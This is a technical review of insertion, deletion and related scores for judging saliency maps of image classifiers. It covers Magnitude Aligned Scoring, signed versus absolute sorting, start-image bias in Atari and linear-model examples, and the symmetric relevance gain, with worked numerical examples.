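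Zhang and McMillan also offer a restricted optimiser. At each step, a filter called ClipGrad blocks changes that would push the network's internal activity further from its values on the original photograph. A looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original from becoming more active. On ImageNet, the strict filter gives insertion scores of 0.512 on VGG16 and 0.590 on ResNet50, and the looser one gives 0.566 and 0.626. Both produce a black-image success rate of 0.1% on these two networks. When the important channels are off, they also keep about as much of their score as ordinary methods do. The strict version takes 1.6 seconds per map, compared with 6.3 seconds for RISE, so it is fast enough to use as a reference.

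The choice between these ceilings affects comparisons between models. The table gives RISE's raw insertion scores in the same experiments, then each score as a share of each ceiling. The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 species.

| Reference | ImageNet, VGG16 | ImageNet, ResNet50 | Birds, VGG16 | Birds, ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.697 | 0.583 |
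| Share of unrestricted EQO | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Share with the looser filter | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Share with the strict filter | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

On ImageNet, RISE has a higher raw score on ResNet50, but its share of the ceiling is slightly higher on VGG16 under two of the three references. The gaps are so small that it is safest to call the two models equal. On the birds, VGG16 leads under every ceiling. The unrestricted ceilings of the two models are almost the same there, at 0.778 and 0.772, so a difference in achievable area can't explain the lead.

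The filtered versions are not true ceilings either, since Grad-CAM scores 0.728 on the birds with VGG16, while the strict filter scores 0.724. Using the highest score that any method reaches on each image would make the reference depend on which methods are compared, with the same drawbacks as min–max scaling. Fixing one optimiser and its settings in advance is safer, although a few maps will score above 1.

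The optimiser also has to use the same start image as the test, because a ceiling calculated with one kind of masking can be badly wrong for another. On 500 photographs with VGG16, unrestricted EQO scored 0.682 when masked pixels had a constant colour and 0.888 when they were blurred.

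## Whether the size of attribution values matters

The values in saliency maps vary widely in size. RISE values, for example, are averages of probabilities, while the gradients of a logit have no fixed range. These differences do not distort insertion scores, because the test uses the values only to sort the pixels. Any rescaling that keeps the order leaves the partly masked images, the model's outputs and the area under the curve unchanged. Such rescalings include multiplying a map by a positive number, adding a constant to every value, and min–max scaling the map so that its values run from 0 to 1. Min–max scaling the insertion scores of competing methods is a different operation, and it can change which method leads on average.

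*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) proves that adding a constant to every value in a map leaves the scores unchanged, and tests this on maps for 1,000 images from each of two datasets. Adding between 5% and 50% of a map's highest value to all its pixels did not change the insertion, deletion or information-curve scores at all.

The invariance holds only if the whole map is rescaled in the same way. The attribution method of Yuan and colleagues ranks image patches and words together, and it multiplies all patch values by one number so that image and text each get their estimated share of the influence on the answer. Suppose two patches have values of 0.2 and 0.1, and two words have values of 0.6 and 0.3. Multiplying the patch values by 4 gives 0.8 and 0.4. The order within each group stays the same, but the joint order changes from word,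 word, patch, patch to patch, word, patch, word. Scaling the three colour channels of a map separately before combining them can reorder pixels in the same way.

Rounding can also erase the original order of pixels by giving them the same value. An ordinary grayscale file has 256 possible values for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 map, so an average of 196 pixels share each value.

### Signed values

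Taking absolute values does change the order. Suppose the output on the start image is 0.40, and restoring a pixel always changes the output by the same amount, whatever else is visible. A saliency map gives each of five pixels exactly that amount:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | +0.30 | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The original output is 0.60. These are the insertion curves for three ways of sorting the map:

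| Sorted by | Order | Curve | Raw score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed value | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Absolute value | 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.50, 0.65, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Positive part, pixel 5 before pixel 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 0.40, 0.70, 0.85, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.73 |

Random ordering scores 0.50 on average. Although the map is perfectly accurate, taking absolute values removes about two thirds of its advantage over random ordering, because pixel 5 is then restored second even though it lowers the output. Setting negative values to zero ties pixels 4 and 5, so the score is 0.73 or 0.75, depending on which the program restores first.

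Signed sorting isn't right for every method, though. The sign of a plain gradient shows whether the output would rise if the pixel became brighter. But restoring a pixel may make it brighter or darker than it was in the start image, so the output may rise or fall when a pixel with a negative gradient is restored. Absolute values therefore make more sense for plain gradients and SmoothGrad than for integrated gradients, which multiply the gradient by the change in the pixel.

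Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, sorted the same maps both ways. They propose Reveal-IG, which replaces the single images on the path of integrated gradients with distributions of noisy images that narrow towards the original. They compared it with seven other methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table gives insertion minus deletion, on which random ordering would score about zero, for six of the eight methods on ResNet-50, with 95% intervals.

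| Method | Sorted by absolute value | Sorted by positive part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.199 ± 0.008 | 0.085 ± 0.004 |
| Reveal-IG | 0.196 ± 0.008 | 0.234 ± 0.009 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.165 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.133 ± 0.007 | 0.104 ± 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.080 ± 0.006 | 0.076 ± 0.005 |
| Plain gradient | 0.021 ± 0.006 | 0.004 ± 0.004 |

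Blur integrated gradients drop from first place to fifth, and SmoothGrad loses almost all of its score, as one would expect if its signs carry little information about restoring pixels. Most of the effects of dividing by t are much smaller. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Reveal-IG leads under both conventions, but SmoothGrad's score again falls, from 0.326 to 0.053.

Sorting by positive part ties all the pixels with negative values, so part of each curve depends on how the program breaks the tie. Sorting by signed value would have avoided this. Hesse et al. (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, evaluated 23 methods and found that raw attribution values are better than earlier work had suggested, which is another reason not to discard signs by default.

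Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every map and then min–max scaled it to put all methods on one scale, since Grad-CAM values are never negative but gradients can be. Their benchmark has no insertion test, but in one, taking absolute values could change the result, while min–max scaling could not. The order of the two steps also matters. If the five pixels are min–max scaled first, their values become 1, 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so taking absolute values has no effect and the signed order is preserved.

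### Colour channels, patches and ties

Gradient methods produce three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the tester has to combine them into one. Here are three pixels and four ways of doing so:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Signed sum | Absolute value of the sum | Largest absolute value | Sum of absolute values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | +0.50, −0.45, +0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
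| Q | +0.20, +0.20, +0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| R | −0.55, 0, 0 | −0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Order | | Q, P, R | Q, R, P | R, P, Q | P, Q, R |

Each rule gives a different order. Murphy and Shrestha sum the signed channel values, then sort by absolute value or positive part. Martino and Tschiatschek use the largest absolute value of the three channels for their insertion scores, but the sum of absolute values for their printed heatmaps. The insertion test restores all three channels of a pixel together, so the signed sum is the natural choice if the values are meant to add up to a change in the output. The largest absolute value would put pixel P well ahead of Q, although P's channel values nearly cancel.

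Averaging a map over patches raises the same problem, because positive and negative values cancel within a patch unless the tester takes absolute values first. If the patches differ in size, as superpixels do, it also matters whether the tester ranks them by sum or by mean. Suppose a region of 400 pixels adds 0.40 to the output and a region of 100 pixels adds 0.20. Both curves start at zero and rise evenly within each region. Sorting by the sum puts the large region first and gives an area of 0.26. Sorting by the mean puts the small region first, because it adds more per pixel, and gives 0.34. If the horizontal axis counted regions instead of pixels, the large region should come first.

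Some methods produce ties by design. LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same value, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. Integrated gradients with a black attribution baseline give all black pixels a value of zero, because those pixels don't change along the path. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, point out that this happens even when dark pixels are important to the classifier. Sorting by absolute value would restore a black dog last, while sorting by signed value would restore it before all the negative pixels.

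A common way to break ties is to keep the pixels in their stored order, which restores a tied region row by row from the top. Breaking ties at random scatters the restored pixels, and a classifier may respond differently. The size of the tie limits the effect on the score. If 30% of the pixels share a value and the output is a probability, breaking the tie differently can change the score by at most 0.30, and usually by far less. A tester can measure the effect by repeating the test with several random tie-breaks.

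### Magnitude Aligned Scoring

Walker and colleagues consider it a defect that adding a constant to every value leaves the score unchanged. In their view, a pixel's value should be proportional to the change it causes in the output. Doubling all values preserves the ratio between two pixels' values, but adding a constant does not, so a good test's score should change when a constant is added. Their alternative, Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS), compares how far the output has recovered with the share of the map's total value that belongs to the pixels restored so far.

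The insertion version works as follows, in the form that Martino and Tschiatschek use:

1. Sort the pixels by absolute value and run the insertion test.
2. Apply endpoint normalisation with clipping to the outputs, and replace each point by the highest value so far. This gives the model response r_k.
3. Compute the share of the total attribution mass, meaning the sum of absolute values, that belongs to the pixels restored by step k:

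m_k = (sum of |A_i| over the restored pixels)/(sum of |A_i| over all pixels)

4. Subtract the mismatch between the two from the response, and clip the result:

z_k = clip(r_k − |r_k − m_k|, 0, 1)

5. Take the area under this score curve:

MAS = (1/K) × (z_0/2 + z_1 + … + z_(K−1) + z_K/2)

A higher value is better. Walker and colleagues also rescale the final curve to run from 0 to 1. The deletion version adds the mismatch instead of subtracting it, because lower deletion scores are better.

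Take the photograph of the dog again, with its insertion curve of 0.10, 0.60, 0.85, 0.90, 0.90 for the order head, body, grass, sky. The model response is 0, 0.625, 0.938, 1, 1. These three maps all give that order, so they all have a raw insertion score of 0.71:

| Map | Head, body, grass, sky | Share of mass m_k | Score curve z_k | MAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60, 0.30, 0.08, 0.02 | 0, 0.60, 0.90, 0.98, 1 | 0, 0.60, 0.90, 0.98, 1 | 0.745 |
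| Flat | 0.55, 0.50, 0.40, 0.38 | 0, 0.30, 0.57, 0.79, 1 | 0, 0.30, 0.57, 0.79, 1 | 0.542 |
| Steep | 0.97, 0.015, 0.010, 0.005 | 0, 0.97, 0.985, 0.995, 1 | 0, 0.28, 0.89, 0.995, 1 | 0.666 |

The flat map scores lowest because it gives the grass and the sky nearly as much attribution as the head. The steep map loses points because it gives 97% of the attribution to the head, which alone restores only 62.5% of the response.

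For the first two maps, the score curve is identical to the mass curve, because subtracting the mismatch leaves m_k whenever m_k is at or below r_k. If m_k is above r_k, the result is 2r_k − m_k, or zero if that is negative. The score curve therefore never rises above the lower of the two curves, and when the model recovers quickly, MAS measures little more than how concentrated the map is.

This limit depends on the Gini index G, a measure of concentration that is 0 when all pixels have equal values and close to 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total value. For a map with many pixels, the area under the mass curve is (1 + G)/2, so a map with G = 0.5 cannot score more than 0.75 on MAS insertion, however well it orders the pixels.

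Walker and colleagues illustrate this effect with two maps for a photograph of a warplane. One came from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, and the other from left integrated gradients, which use only the early part of the path. Left integrated gradients had the larger area under the model response, 0.992 against 0.975, but also the larger average mismatch, 0.183 against 0.067. Guided backpropagation therefore had the higher final score, 0.908 against 0.809. The model recovered almost at once in both cases, so nearly all of the final difference comes from how concentrated the maps are. Walker and colleagues consider this the correct result because the losing map is visibly noisier, but a map's appearance doesn't show whether the classifier ignores the scattered pixels.

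They also tested whether MAS ranks methods more consistently. They scored three methods on 5,000 images and used Krippendorff's α to measure how well the rankings agreed across images, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. On ImageNet, α rose from 0.479 for ordinary insertion to 0.634 for MAS insertion with ResNet-101, and from 0.128 to 0.491 with a vision transformer. MAS rankings also changed less when the start image changed.

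Both results are advantages for a benchmark, but they are weak evidence that MAS measures the right thing. The Gini index alone would probably rank methods very consistently, since some methods nearly always produce more concentrated maps than others. Changing the start image would not affect it either. Walker and colleagues also chose methods whose maps look very different, which makes it easier to rank them consistently by concentration.

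### How MAS changes the leading method

Martino and Tschiatschek report both scores. Blur integrated gradients have the highest endpoint-normalised insertion score on all six classifiers. FRInGe, their own method, has the highest MAS insertion score on five, and blur integrated gradients lead on VGG-19. The table gives the means with half the width of their 95% intervals:

| Classifier | Insertion, blur | Insertion, FRInGe | MAS, blur | MAS, FRInGe |
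| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3 | 0.758 ± 0.013 | 0.709 ± 0.014 | 0.735 ± 0.009 | 0.761 ± 0.009 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.563 ± 0.015 | 0.492 ± 0.016 | 0.577 ± 0.014 | 0.597 ± 0.015 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.621 ± 0.015 | 0.581 ± 0.016 | 0.619 ± 0.014 | 0.648 ± 0.014 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.694 ± 0.016 | 0.641 ± 0.017 | 0.662 ± 0.013 | 0.679 ± 0.014 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.704 ± 0.015 | 0.681 ± 0.016 | 0.666 ± 0.012 | 0.691 ± 0.013 |
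| VGG-19 | 0.567 ± 0.015 | 0.503 ± 0.016 | 0.596 ± 0.014 | 0.588 ± 0.015 |

The two methods' insertion intervals overlap only on ResNet-152. Their MAS intervals are clearly separate only on Inception-v3 and narrowly separate on ResNet-50, so FRInGe's lead on MAS is less certain than its deficit on insertion. A paired test on the per-image differences would settle more of these cases than comparing intervals.

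Concentration could account for much of the reversal. FRInGe has a higher Gini index than blur integrated gradients on every classifier, for example 0.723 against 0.655 on Inception-v3. Other methods on that classifier show the same pattern. SmoothGrad, with a Gini index of 0.540, falls from third on insertion to seventh on MAS. IG², a variant of integrated gradients whose path is guided by a counterfactual image, has an index of 0.739 and rises from tenth to fourth. FRInGe leads on MAS deletion on only three of the six classifiers, though one would expect it to do well there too if its values were simply better proportioned.

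The two columns also differ in ways other than how they treat magnitude. Martino and Tschiatschek use different kinds of blur for the two start images, and MAS takes a running maximum and leaves out some images. To isolate the effect of magnitude, they would have to report the area under r_k from the MAS test before subtracting the mismatch.

### Ranking pixels and apportioning the output

A method may be designed only to rank pixels, but MAS also tests the size of its values. RISE, for instance, gives even a useless pixel a value near the model's average output over all masks, much like the sky in the flat map. Min–max scaling the flat map subtracts that shared amount and raises its MAS from 0.542 to 0.746, slightly above map A's. Papers that use MAS need to state whether they applied this scaling, because it can decide a comparison by MAS even though it doesn't change insertion scores.

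The magnitudes can also come from a separate step. Walker et al., in *Metric-Driven Attributions for Vision Transformers*, first rank the patches of an image and then assign a magnitude to each patch without changing the ranking. The second step can improve MAS without changing the insertion score, so a low MAS is not a reason to reject a ranking.

Integrated gradients are meant to apportion the output, because their values add up to a change in it. However, Kavak and Wachinger define this change for logits, while MAS uses probabilities and starts from a blurred image. MAS also ignores signs. The five-pixel map gives every pixel its exact effect, but its MAS is only 0.65. Restoring pixel 1 lifts the output above its original value, so the model response is at its maximum from the first step, but pixel 1 holds only 37.5% of the mass. A map that gave all the mass to pixel 1 would score 0.90,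 despite being wrong about the other four pixels.

The case for MAS is strongest when people read colour intensity as an amount. Someone checking whether a classifier relies on the background would draw different conclusions from map A and the flat map. In the flat map, the sky is 69% as intense as the head, which suggests that the classifier uses the whole photograph. The insertion score cannot detect this difference. The difference could be the most important fact about the map for someone who compares intensities, though it is irrelevant to someone who only wants to find the most important region.

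For that purpose, the tester should calculate MAS from the values that people actually see. Martino and Tschiatschek's printed heatmaps combine the colour channels differently from their MAS calculation and cut off all values above the 99th percentile. On a 224 by 224 image, this cutoff gives the top 500 or so pixels the same colour, however much their values differ. Their MAS results therefore describe the underlying attributions, and the printed heatmaps could score differently.

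## How the start image favours some methods

Insertion scores depend on what the tester puts in place of the missing pixels, though not on the size of the values in a saliency map. Some attribution methods also mask pixels. Occlusion with a black patch, for instance, measures how far the output falls when a region turns black. An insertion test with a black start image measures nearly the same thing, how far the output rises when the original pixels replace a black region. A method can therefore score highest because it masks pixels in the same way as the test.

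Take a photograph of a white dog with a black nose, and a very simple classifier whose output for "dog" is

0.6 − 0.6 × (brightness of the nose) + 0.2 × (brightness of the fur)

Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, so the output on the photograph is 0.8. Painting the nose black changes nothing, because it is black already, while painting the fur black lowers the output by 0.2. Black occlusion therefore ranks the fur first. Painting the nose mid-gray lowers the output by 0.3, and painting the fur mid-gray lowers it by 0.1, so gray occlusion ranks the nose first. These are the raw insertion scores of the two maps:

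| Map | Black start image | Gray start image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black occlusion | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gray occlusion | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Each map gets the higher insertion score when the start image matches the colour of that map's own patches. Both maps are accurate, but they describe the classifier's response to different changes.

Ratio and endpoint normalisation can't remove this advantage. For a given start image, both maps have the same t and b, so normalising with these values can't change the methods' order on an image. A correction would have to subtract a different amount from each method's score, but the insertion test doesn't measure how much of a score comes from the match.

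### Black and gray patches in Atari games

The effect is large in the experiments of Huber and colleagues on game-playing agents. They ran each insertion test twice, once from a black screen and once from a screen of uniform random noise. They first made occlusion maps with black patches, and later repeated the test with gray patches and all other settings unchanged. These are the mean scores for Pac-Man, measured on Q-values and divided by the original output:

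| Saliency maps | Black start image | Noise start image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion with black patches | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with gray patches | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| Random values | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Changing the start image reverses the ranking of the two versions of occlusion. Each version even scores below random maps with one of the start images, black occlusion with noise and gray occlusion with black. Someone who ran only one of the tests would conclude that one version was excellent and the other worse than random.

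Most of the screen in these games is black, so a black patch on the background changes nothing, whereas a gray patch adds something new. The good match between gray patches and random noise is less obvious, but it may arise because uniform noise is mid-gray on average.

The scores vary a lot between game states, with standard deviations of 3.2 and 3.5 for the two highest means in the table. But with 1,000 states, the difference between a mean of 3 and a mean of 0.5 is far too large to be sampling noise, even though neighbouring states from the same game are not independent.

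In Frostbite, the ranking of black and gray occlusion also reverses with the start image. Black occlusion scored 5.65 on black and 0.56 on noise, while gray occlusion scored 0.50 and 3.54. In Space Invaders, black occlusion also did better on black and gray occlusion did better on noise, although black occlusion still beat random maps on noise. Breakout is the exception, since black occlusion beat gray occlusion with both start images.

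Blurring is not neutral either. When the test measured Pac-Man advantages, SARFA, which looks for regions with a specific effect on the chosen action, scored 1.70 from a black start image and −0.74 from a noise image using black patches. With blurred patches, it scored 0.23 from black and 1.12 from noise.

Huber and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem by testing 4,918 parameter settings and choosing among them by the average result over both start images and both outputs. With the chosen settings, no method did well on every version of the test. RISE came closest, but it scored much lower than the version of occlusion or SARFA that suited each test.

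### Why it happens even in a linear model

Picard and colleagues trace the problem to its simplest form, a model that adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Suppose the model has two features with weights w = (3, 1), and the input is x = (1, 4). The output is 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7. Six attribution methods give these values:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Restored first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
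| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | 3 | 1 | Feature 1 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion | 3 | 4 | Feature 2 |
| RISE | 5 | 5.5 | Feature 2 |

The plain gradient is the weight, and adding noise to the input doesn't change it, so SmoothGrad gives the same values. The methods in the second row multiply the weight by the input, provided that integrated gradients and occlusion use zero as their reference. RISE, with masks that hide each feature half the time, shifts and shrinks those products without changing their order.

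If the start image sets both features to zero, restoring feature i adds w_i x_i to the output. Restoring a feature early affects every later point of the curve, so the best order puts the largest product first. Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this order.

Picard and colleagues then mask each feature by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to it, and conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are optimal. Adding noise to a feature changes the output by w_i times the noise, whatever the value of x_i, so only the weights matter. But the proposition has the direction wrong. The noise averages 0.5, which raises the output from 7 to 9 in this example, so restoring the feature with the largest weight lowers the output most. The plain gradient's order is then the worst one for insertion, and for deletion as well. The result does hold when the noise lowers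 the output on average, as numbers between −1 and 0 would here:

| Restored first | Start from zeros | Added noise, average +0.5 | Added noise, average −0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature 1 | 3.25 | 7.75 | 6.25 |
| Feature 2 | 3.75 | 8.25 | 5.75 |

If the added noise averages zero, every order has the same expected score.

This error doesn't affect the main conclusion, which follows from a more general formula. If masking replaces feature i with a value r_i, then restoring it changes the output by

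w_i (x_i − r_i)

This is the value that integrated gradients assign to the feature when r is the attribution baseline. In a linear model, integrated gradients are therefore guaranteed the best possible insertion score when the attribution baseline equals the start image, but not when the two differ.

The formula also covers masks that replace a feature with noise, as in the image experiments of Picard and colleagues. On average, uniform noise between 0 and 1 acts like a constant of 0.5, and noise with a mean of zero acts like zero. Gray occlusion did well on uniform noise with Huber's agents, as the formula would predict, even though those agents are not linear.

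### Why insertion rankings looked steadier

Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They compared eleven ways of masking pixels:

- black, the average or median colour of the dataset, the average colour of the image, or a random colour
- uniform or normal noise
- pixels shuffled across the whole image or within a small area
- images with the strengths or the positions of their wave patterns scrambled

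The deletion ranking changed greatly with the kind of masking, while the insertion ranking, based on 14,000 saliency maps, changed much less. The insertion ranking was somewhat less stable on a vision transformer, with nine kinds of masking and 6,000 maps.

They nevertheless distrust the insertion test more than the deletion test. They measure how unfamiliar a masked image is to the network by the distance between the network's internal features for that image and those for the nearest training image. On average, about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones.

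Their explanation is that every insertion test begins with an image unfamiliar to the network, so methods that make the image familiar within a few steps score higher. The same methods may be good at this from any start image. The ranking would then be stable across start images because it mostly reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images, which is not what a saliency map is supposed to explain.

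The explanation is plausible, but the 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it describes where the area under the curve lies, while a ranking depends only on the gaps between curves. Map A from the four-patch photograph had a deletion curve of 0.90, 0.40, 0.12, 0.10, 0.10. The first half of the test contributes 81% of the area because the output has collapsed by the halfway point. Any good map gets most of its deletion score from nearly intact images in this way, and much of that area is common to all methods. Measuring how unfamiliar the images are at the steps where the methods' curves separate would be more informative.

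Whether the rankings stay steady may also depend on which start images and methods the tester includes. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred copy of the photograph as the start image for insertion, but the eleven masks don't include one. In the Atari games, insertion rankings changed completely.

Schinagl and colleagues may provide another example. On the classifier ViT-B/16, they compared TIS, which removes sets of patches from a vision transformer's input, with the metric-driven method of Walker et al., which searches for a patch order that scores well on the tests themselves. Averaged over black, gray and blurred start images, TIS had the higher insertion score, 0.638 to 0.611. Under Walker et al.'s protocol, which uses only a blurred start image, the metric-driven method scored higher, 0.856 to 0.761. The start image may not be the only cause of the reversal, because this protocol also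 uses 5,000 selected photographs that the classifier recognises with high confidence.

### Removing information without making strange images

According to Picard and colleagues, a good start image removes the information in the masked pixels but still resembles the network's training images. They measured removal by the fall in the network's logits and resemblance by the distance to the nearest training image. The existing masks that removed more information also produced images that were less like the training images.

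One proposal is to use a masking image specific to each network. An optimiser searches for an image that makes all the features entering the last layer zero, so only that layer's fixed bias terms determine the logits. To keep the image reasonably natural, the optimiser holds the strength of each wave pattern at its dataset average and adjusts only the positions. The resulting image is the same for every photograph but looks very different from one network to the next.

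This image achieved a better trade-off than the other masks. It also keeps b low, unless the last layer's bias terms strongly favour one class. However, the better trade-off doesn't prove that the ranking of methods is more accurate. The optimiser may not reach zero exactly, and partly restored photographs can still contain artificial edges. Each network also has its own start image, which makes networks harder to compare.

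The other option is to fill the gaps realistically. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tested five fillings:

- the average colour of the dataset
- a colour taken from the image
- pixels from another photograph
- a simple extension of the surrounding pixels
- new content from a diffusion model, which generates realistic images

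Each filling was judged by the score of a random ordering, with higher scores counted as better, on the grounds that a network that still recognises the object in a partly masked image gives reliable outputs. The diffusion model did best. Pixels from other photographs did badly, probably because they contradict the rest of the image.

How much a mask disrupted a network also depended on the network's training. A ResNet50 trained on elaborately altered images had learned to ignore blank patches, and it still recognised heavily masked photographs that a standard ResNet50 did not. So a person can't tell how much a mask will disrupt a network just by looking at it.

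Picard and colleagues object to filling masked regions with generated content. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow around them. If the tester masks the snow, the diffusion model uses the remaining pixels to generate new snow. The classifier's output barely falls, even though the saliency map correctly marked the snow as important. They also show two very different masks, one of them random, that led to nearly the same reconstructed image and the same deletion score.

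The objection is convincing, and it affects how to interpret the score of a random ordering. A high score can mean that the network works well with missing pixels or that the filling has restored the evidence, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Realistic filling also leaves less room for insertion scores to differ. If random ordering scores R, even a perfect map can improve on it by at most 1 − R. Blücher and colleagues found that the spread between different methods' insertion curves shrank as R rose, with a correlation of −0.92. For deletion, where the room for improvement is R, the correlation was +0.88. Insertion therefore separated the methods least under the fillings that kept images similar to those the network was familiar with.

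### Averaging over several start images

Averaging over several start images is a simple way to avoid relying on one. Schinagl and colleagues average over black, gray and blurred images. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions*, average over black and blurred ones.

For the white dog, both maps average 0.65 over the black and gray start images. This tie is fair, but it depends on weighting the two start images equally. If the tester applies endpoint normalisation before averaging, black occlusion leads by 0.56 to 0.44. Normalisation divides by the gap t − b, which is 0.2 with the black start image and 0.4 with the gray one, so the black start image gets twice the weight.

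An average also depends on which start images it includes. Schinagl and colleagues use three, two of which are plain colours, so a method that masks with a plain colour may do well on two thirds of the test. Replacing one of the plain colours with noise could change which method scores best.

A method can also have a high average despite failing one of the tests. Averaged over the two Pac-Man tests, black occlusion scores 1.81, gray occlusion 1.65 and RISE 1.06, the lowest in the table. But RISE beat random maps on both tests, while each version of occlusion did worse than random on one. A reader who wants a map that works under more than one kind of masking might reasonably prefer RISE.

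Reporting separate scores for each start image, with the score of a random ordering for each, would show all of this. It takes little extra computation because the saliency maps stay the same. With 20 curve steps, another start image requires about 20 more model evaluations per map, while making one RISE map requires thousands. Schinagl and colleagues put their separate results in a supplement, which is a reasonable compromise when the main table is already large.

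Separate scores also make it harder to pick a start image that favours a new method. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone could promote almost any method by picking a suitable test. To prevent this, researchers can choose the start images before they see the results.

### Combining insertion with deletion

Blücher and colleagues propose the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the insertion score minus the deletion score:

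SRG = S − D

Here D is the deletion score. Because both tests mask pixels in the same way, a random ordering has the same expected score R in both. A map gains S − R on insertion and R − D on deletion, and these gains add up to S − D, so R cancels. A random ordering therefore scores zero on average with any start image. Li and colleagues had already used the same difference, reasoning that strange images affect both tests and that subtraction should cancel part of the effect.

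Blücher and colleagues combined five fillings, four patch sizes and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 variants of the test. They used each variant to rank six attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 photographs. The 40 variants produced 23 different rankings by insertion and 17 by deletion, but only 7 by SRG. The SRG rankings differed only in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom of the ranking.

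The scores themselves were also steadier with SRG. For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network layer by layer, the standard deviation over the 40 variants was about 0.11 for insertion, 0.10 for deletion and 0.02 for SRG. That is a large improvement, but 0.02 is also the gap between plain gradients (0.25) and integrated gradients (0.23) in the final comparison.

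Picard and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 attribution methods and ten kinds of masking, and found that SRG rankings still depended on the masking about as much as the other rankings did. They suspect that the earlier test lacked masks that remove a lot of information. The number of methods may also matter, because 12 methods form 66 pairs that could swap places, while six form only 15.

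The white dog shows why SRG can fail. The two maps restore the nose and the fur in opposite orders, so each map's deletion score is the other's insertion score. With the black start image, black occlusion has an SRG of 0.75 − 0.65 = 0.10, and gray occlusion has −0.10. With the gray start image, the two values are swapped. SRG removes the score of a random ordering, which all methods share. It does not remove the advantage a method gets when its occlusion colour matches the start image, because that advantage improves both its insertion and deletion scores.

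SRG also remains partly dependent on b and t. Blücher and colleagues give its maximum as 1, but if the insertion curve jumps straight from b to t and the deletion curve jumps straight from t to b, SRG is about t − b. If the output is 0.45 on a blurred start image and 0.90 on the original, the best score is about 0.45 unless the curves leave that range. Comparing SRG across start images or models therefore still requires normalisation. Dividing SRG by t − b gives the difference between the two endpoint-normalised scores.

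The cancellation also requires both tests to use the same masking. Many papers follow Petsiuk and colleagues and use a blurred image for insertion but a constant colour for deletion. A random ordering then usually scores above zero, because a classifier tends to recognise more in a half-blurred photograph than in a half-blank one. This shift doesn't change how methods rank on one model, but a score of zero no longer means "no better than random".

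SRG is a better summary than insertion alone, but it doesn't justify using only one start image. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) uses SRG to compare many combinations of settings, but always fills masked pixels with the image's average colour, so its ranking could change with a different filling.

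### Matching the attribution baseline to the start image

A tester could instead have every method mask the image the same way the test does. If the start image is gray, occlusion, RISE and LIME can use gray patches, and integrated gradients can use a gray attribution baseline. All four would then measure the network's response to the same change, and none would have the advantage of matching the start image better than the others.

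Blücher and colleagues measured how much matching is worth for Shapley values, which also rely on masking. They calculated the values with four fillings and tested each set with the same four. The table shows how much SRG each mismatched set lost compared with the matching one:

| Filling in the test | Values made with average colour | Other photographs | Colour from the image | Surrounding pixels |
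| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average colour | match | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| Other photographs | 0.065 | match | 0.061 | 0.072 |
| Colour from the image | 0.007 | −0.002 | match | 0.036 |
| Surrounding pixels | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.062 | match |

Matching was best in three of the four tests and lost the other by only 0.002. The largest loss was 0.072 in SRG, of which insertion accounts for about 0.058 and deletion for 0.015 (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). So although Picard and colleagues found steadier rankings with insertion, that doesn't mean insertion is less sensitive to a match.

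Blücher and colleagues find these results reassuring, because even the worst mismatched Shapley values beat every other kind of method. With the surrounding-pixel filling, they scored 0.40, ahead of LRP at 0.35. But a difference of 0.07 is more than enough to determine which of two methods ranks higher when their scores are closer, as with plain and integrated gradients.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM have no attribution baseline, so they can't be matched to the start image. A comparison in which all other methods are matched could therefore put them at a disadvantage, although it would correctly show which maps best predict the effect of that particular masking.

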